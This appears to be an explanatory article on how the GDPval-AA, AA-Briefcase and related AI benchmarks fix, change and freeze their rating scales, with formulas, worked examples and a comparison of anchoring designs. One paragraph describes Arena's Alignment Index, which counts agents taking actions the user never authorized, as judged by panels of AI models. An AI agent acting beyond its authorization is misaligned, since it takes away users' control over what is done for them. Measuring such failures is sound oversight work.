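Artificial Analysis has changed the reference point of its GDPval-AA benchmark twice in less than a year. The benchmark is its version of GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work in 44 occupations, with tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a stage plan for a touring band. AI judges compare two models' files for the same task without knowing which model made which, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns their choices into ratings. The table covers the benchmark through 2026.

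| Period in 2026 | What fixed the scale | Some ratings from the period |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | The original baseline | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) 1777, later 1769; Claude Opus 4.8 (max) 1890 |
| June to September | Human experts at 1000 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 1189; its July update 1559 |
| Since September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) 1866; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) 1746 |

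The top ratings for office work, 1890 in June and 1866 in November, are on different scales, so the lower number does not mean that the best AI model became slightly worse. Claude Opus 5.5, the November leader, is a much newer model than Claude Opus 4.8, the June leader.

Ratings also changed while the baseline stayed the same. In late April, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* (2026) rated GPT-5.5 at 1777 at its highest effort setting and 1757 at the next one down. By 3 June, those ratings were 1769 and 1755. A new estimate of the anchor would have moved both by the same amount, so at least part of the change came from new comparisons.

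Artificial Analysis (2026) switched its baseline to human experts on 16 June. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it also gave the models better software, let them take up to 250 turns and replaced a single judge with a panel of three. The models were now doing the tasks under different conditions, so even a conversion formula between the old and new baselines would not make the two sets of ratings comparable.

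Human experts have an advantage over AI models as a reference point because their finished work stays available when a company shuts down a server, and readers know roughly what a professional can do. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the July update of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 1559 on this scale. By the standard formula, judges should have preferred its work to the experts' about 96% of the time. The judges were AI models, so the score is better evidence of their preferences than of whether an employer would have agreed.

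Such lopsided contests also made comparison with the experts a poor way to tell strong models apart, though Artificial Analysis did not give this as its reason for changing the anchor in September. It may have picked 1600 to keep the new ratings close to the old ones, since the previous model in the same family had been rated 1559.

The change came with a new formula, which altered the spacing between models as well as the starting point. Artificial Analysis now uses a Crowd-BT model, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for unreliable judges. If $p$ is the chance that model $i$ really did better and $\eta$ is the chance that a judge picks the better one, then in its usual form

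$$P(\text{judge picks } i) = \eta\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p)$$

If a model does better 90% of the time and its judges are right 90% of the time, they will pick it in only 82% of comparisons. The ordinary formula turns 82% into a lead of 263 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the 90% and gives the model a lead of 382. Artificial Analysis reported that the order of the models stayed largely the same. But a 100-point lead from August does not represent the same difference in performance as one from October, and subtracting a constant from the scores does not make the leads comparable.

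The new anchor's name also became ambiguous within weeks. DeepSeek released an updated version in October, and in late November Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed it as "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017" at 1746. That is 146 points above the anchor, so judges should prefer the newer version about 70% of the time. The gap between versions of the earlier V4 Flash had been 370 points, although both had the same number of parameters. Anyone who mistakenly used the October version to reproduce the scale would rate every other model 146 points too low.

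The September version is still available to people who know which version they need. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* lists it as an open-weight model under the MIT license, so no company can withdraw it. It has 552 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, but a university lab could rent the hardware for the length of a test.

### When the judges retire

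AI judges are reference models too, since a score depends on them as much as on the questions, but they rarely appear beside the score. Between January and June 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace two of them because Google withdrew them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview replaced Gemini 3 Pro Preview on GDPval-AA, and Gemini 3 Flash replaced a 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a test of factual knowledge. In August the company replaced Gemini 3 Flash as well, this time as an upgrade, and GPT-5.6 Luna became the judge for three tests that had each used a different one. The company may soon have to replace another model, because its version of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, still uses GPT-4.1 as its grader, and OpenAI will shut that model down in January 2027.

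A new judge can raise or lower every model's result at once. On 17 November 2026 Arena changed how it judges agents in its Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as taking actions the user never authorized. AI models from several companies reviewed every sampled session in full, and a failure counted only when most of them agreed. According to Releasebot's reprint of the announcement, the change generally raised failure rates but left the rankings broadly the same. A rise in an agent's failure rate that week was therefore probably due to the new judging rather than to anything its company did.

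In AA-Briefcase, one of its newer tests, Artificial Analysis always gives the same check to the same judge, which keeps models comparable as long as the panel of judges stays the same. For another test, it chose an open-weight Qwen model to play the customer, partly so that the same version would stay available.

### Frozen scores and the clamp

AA-Briefcase gives agents business projects that run over several simulated weeks, with thousands of files to read. It anchors its scale by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. The final rating combines separate ratings for the quality of the analysis, the presentation, and the share of specific requirements met. The first two come from judges comparing pairs of submissions. For the third, Artificial Analysis creates artificial matches from each model's results to put all three ratings on the same kind of scale.

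The test makes up 15% of the company's main index, which is a weighted average of results between 0 and 1. A Bradley–Terry rating has no upper or lower limit. Epoch faces the same difficulty and simply leaves rating-based tests out of the ECI. Artificial Analysis converts the rating $E$ instead:

$$s = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{E - 500}{2000}\right)$$

The clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The anchor, at 1000, gets 0.25. A model at 1700 gets $(1700 - 500)/2000 = 0.60$. The test is worth 15 index points, so that score adds 9 points to the index. Between 500 and 2500, every 100 rating points add 0.75 index points. Above 2500, further improvement adds nothing to the index. Artificial Analysis has reserved the right to change the two numbers in the formula as models progress.

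The company freezes a model's rating on the day it adds the model to the index. Later comparisons can change the model's rating on the AA-Briefcase leaderboard, but the index keeps the old one. Otherwise, readers would see last month's index scores change because a competitor released a new model.

The drawback of fixing each model's score at entry is that the index can rank models differently from the leaderboard. In an invented example, model A enters with a rating of 1700. Two months later, new comparisons lower it to 1660, and model B enters at 1680 in the same fit. B now leads the leaderboard by 20 points. In the index, A keeps its 0.60 and B gets 0.59, so A leads by 0.15 index points. That difference is small, but the leading models are sometimes less than a point apart. The discrepancy grows if ratings drift in one direction, as they would if new competitors kept exposing the same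 weakness in older models.

Artificial Analysis has also unfrozen scores when it needed to. In the first half of 2026 it fixed a rare fault in the software that runs GDPval-AA, then updated the frozen ratings in the index to their latest values. This was sensible, because the company knew the fault had affected the earlier results, but it shows that an operator can still change frozen scores.

Fixing the scale of one test in an index doesn't fix the scale of the whole index. The composite has no anchor model of its own. Its scale comes from the tests it contains, and the company released nine versions of it between January and November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 between September and October as the versions changed. GDPval-AA, whose scale was carefully fixed, left the index in October.

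### What each design keeps

The four designs differ in what a reader can still compare after the operator has added models or changed its data.

| Design | Where it is used | What stays comparable | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor | GDPval-AA, probably Arena's text ratings | Gaps between models in the same fit | Any change in the anchor's own standing, which appears as a change in all the others |
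| Two anchors | ECI | Ratios between gaps in the same fit | A constant size for one point, if later estimates move the anchors closer together or further apart |
| A set of anchors | Arena's agent indexes | Scores before and after new models join | A familiar model that gives the number a meaning |
| Frozen scores | AA-Briefcase within the Artificial Analysis index | A model's published result, unless the operator updates it | Fair comparison between models added at different times |

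The latest fit is more useful for choosing a model today, whichever anchor it uses, because it includes the most evidence and treats old and new models alike. Researchers who want to cite a number that won't change by next year are better off with frozen scores. An operator could publish both. Artificial Analysis almost does, since it shows the current AA-Briefcase rating on one page and uses the frozen one in its index, but a reader would have to work backward through the clamp to recover the frozen rating.

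The set looks like the best design for a list that changes every week, if Arena publishes the names of the models in it. Readers could then check whether any of the models had been withdrawn, or whether they all came from the same few months. Without the names, readers have to trust that a score of 1,487 means the same thing in November and in March.

Any of these operators could also connect an old scale to a new one by publishing a few models' ratings on both when the scale changes. If only the constant had changed, one model would be enough, because the difference between its two ratings would apply to every rating. The September change to GDPval-AA also altered the spacing, so a reader would need several models spread across the scale. The most useful old reference point would be the human experts, because their rating on the DeepSeek scale would show how far above professional work the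 judges place a model rated 1866.
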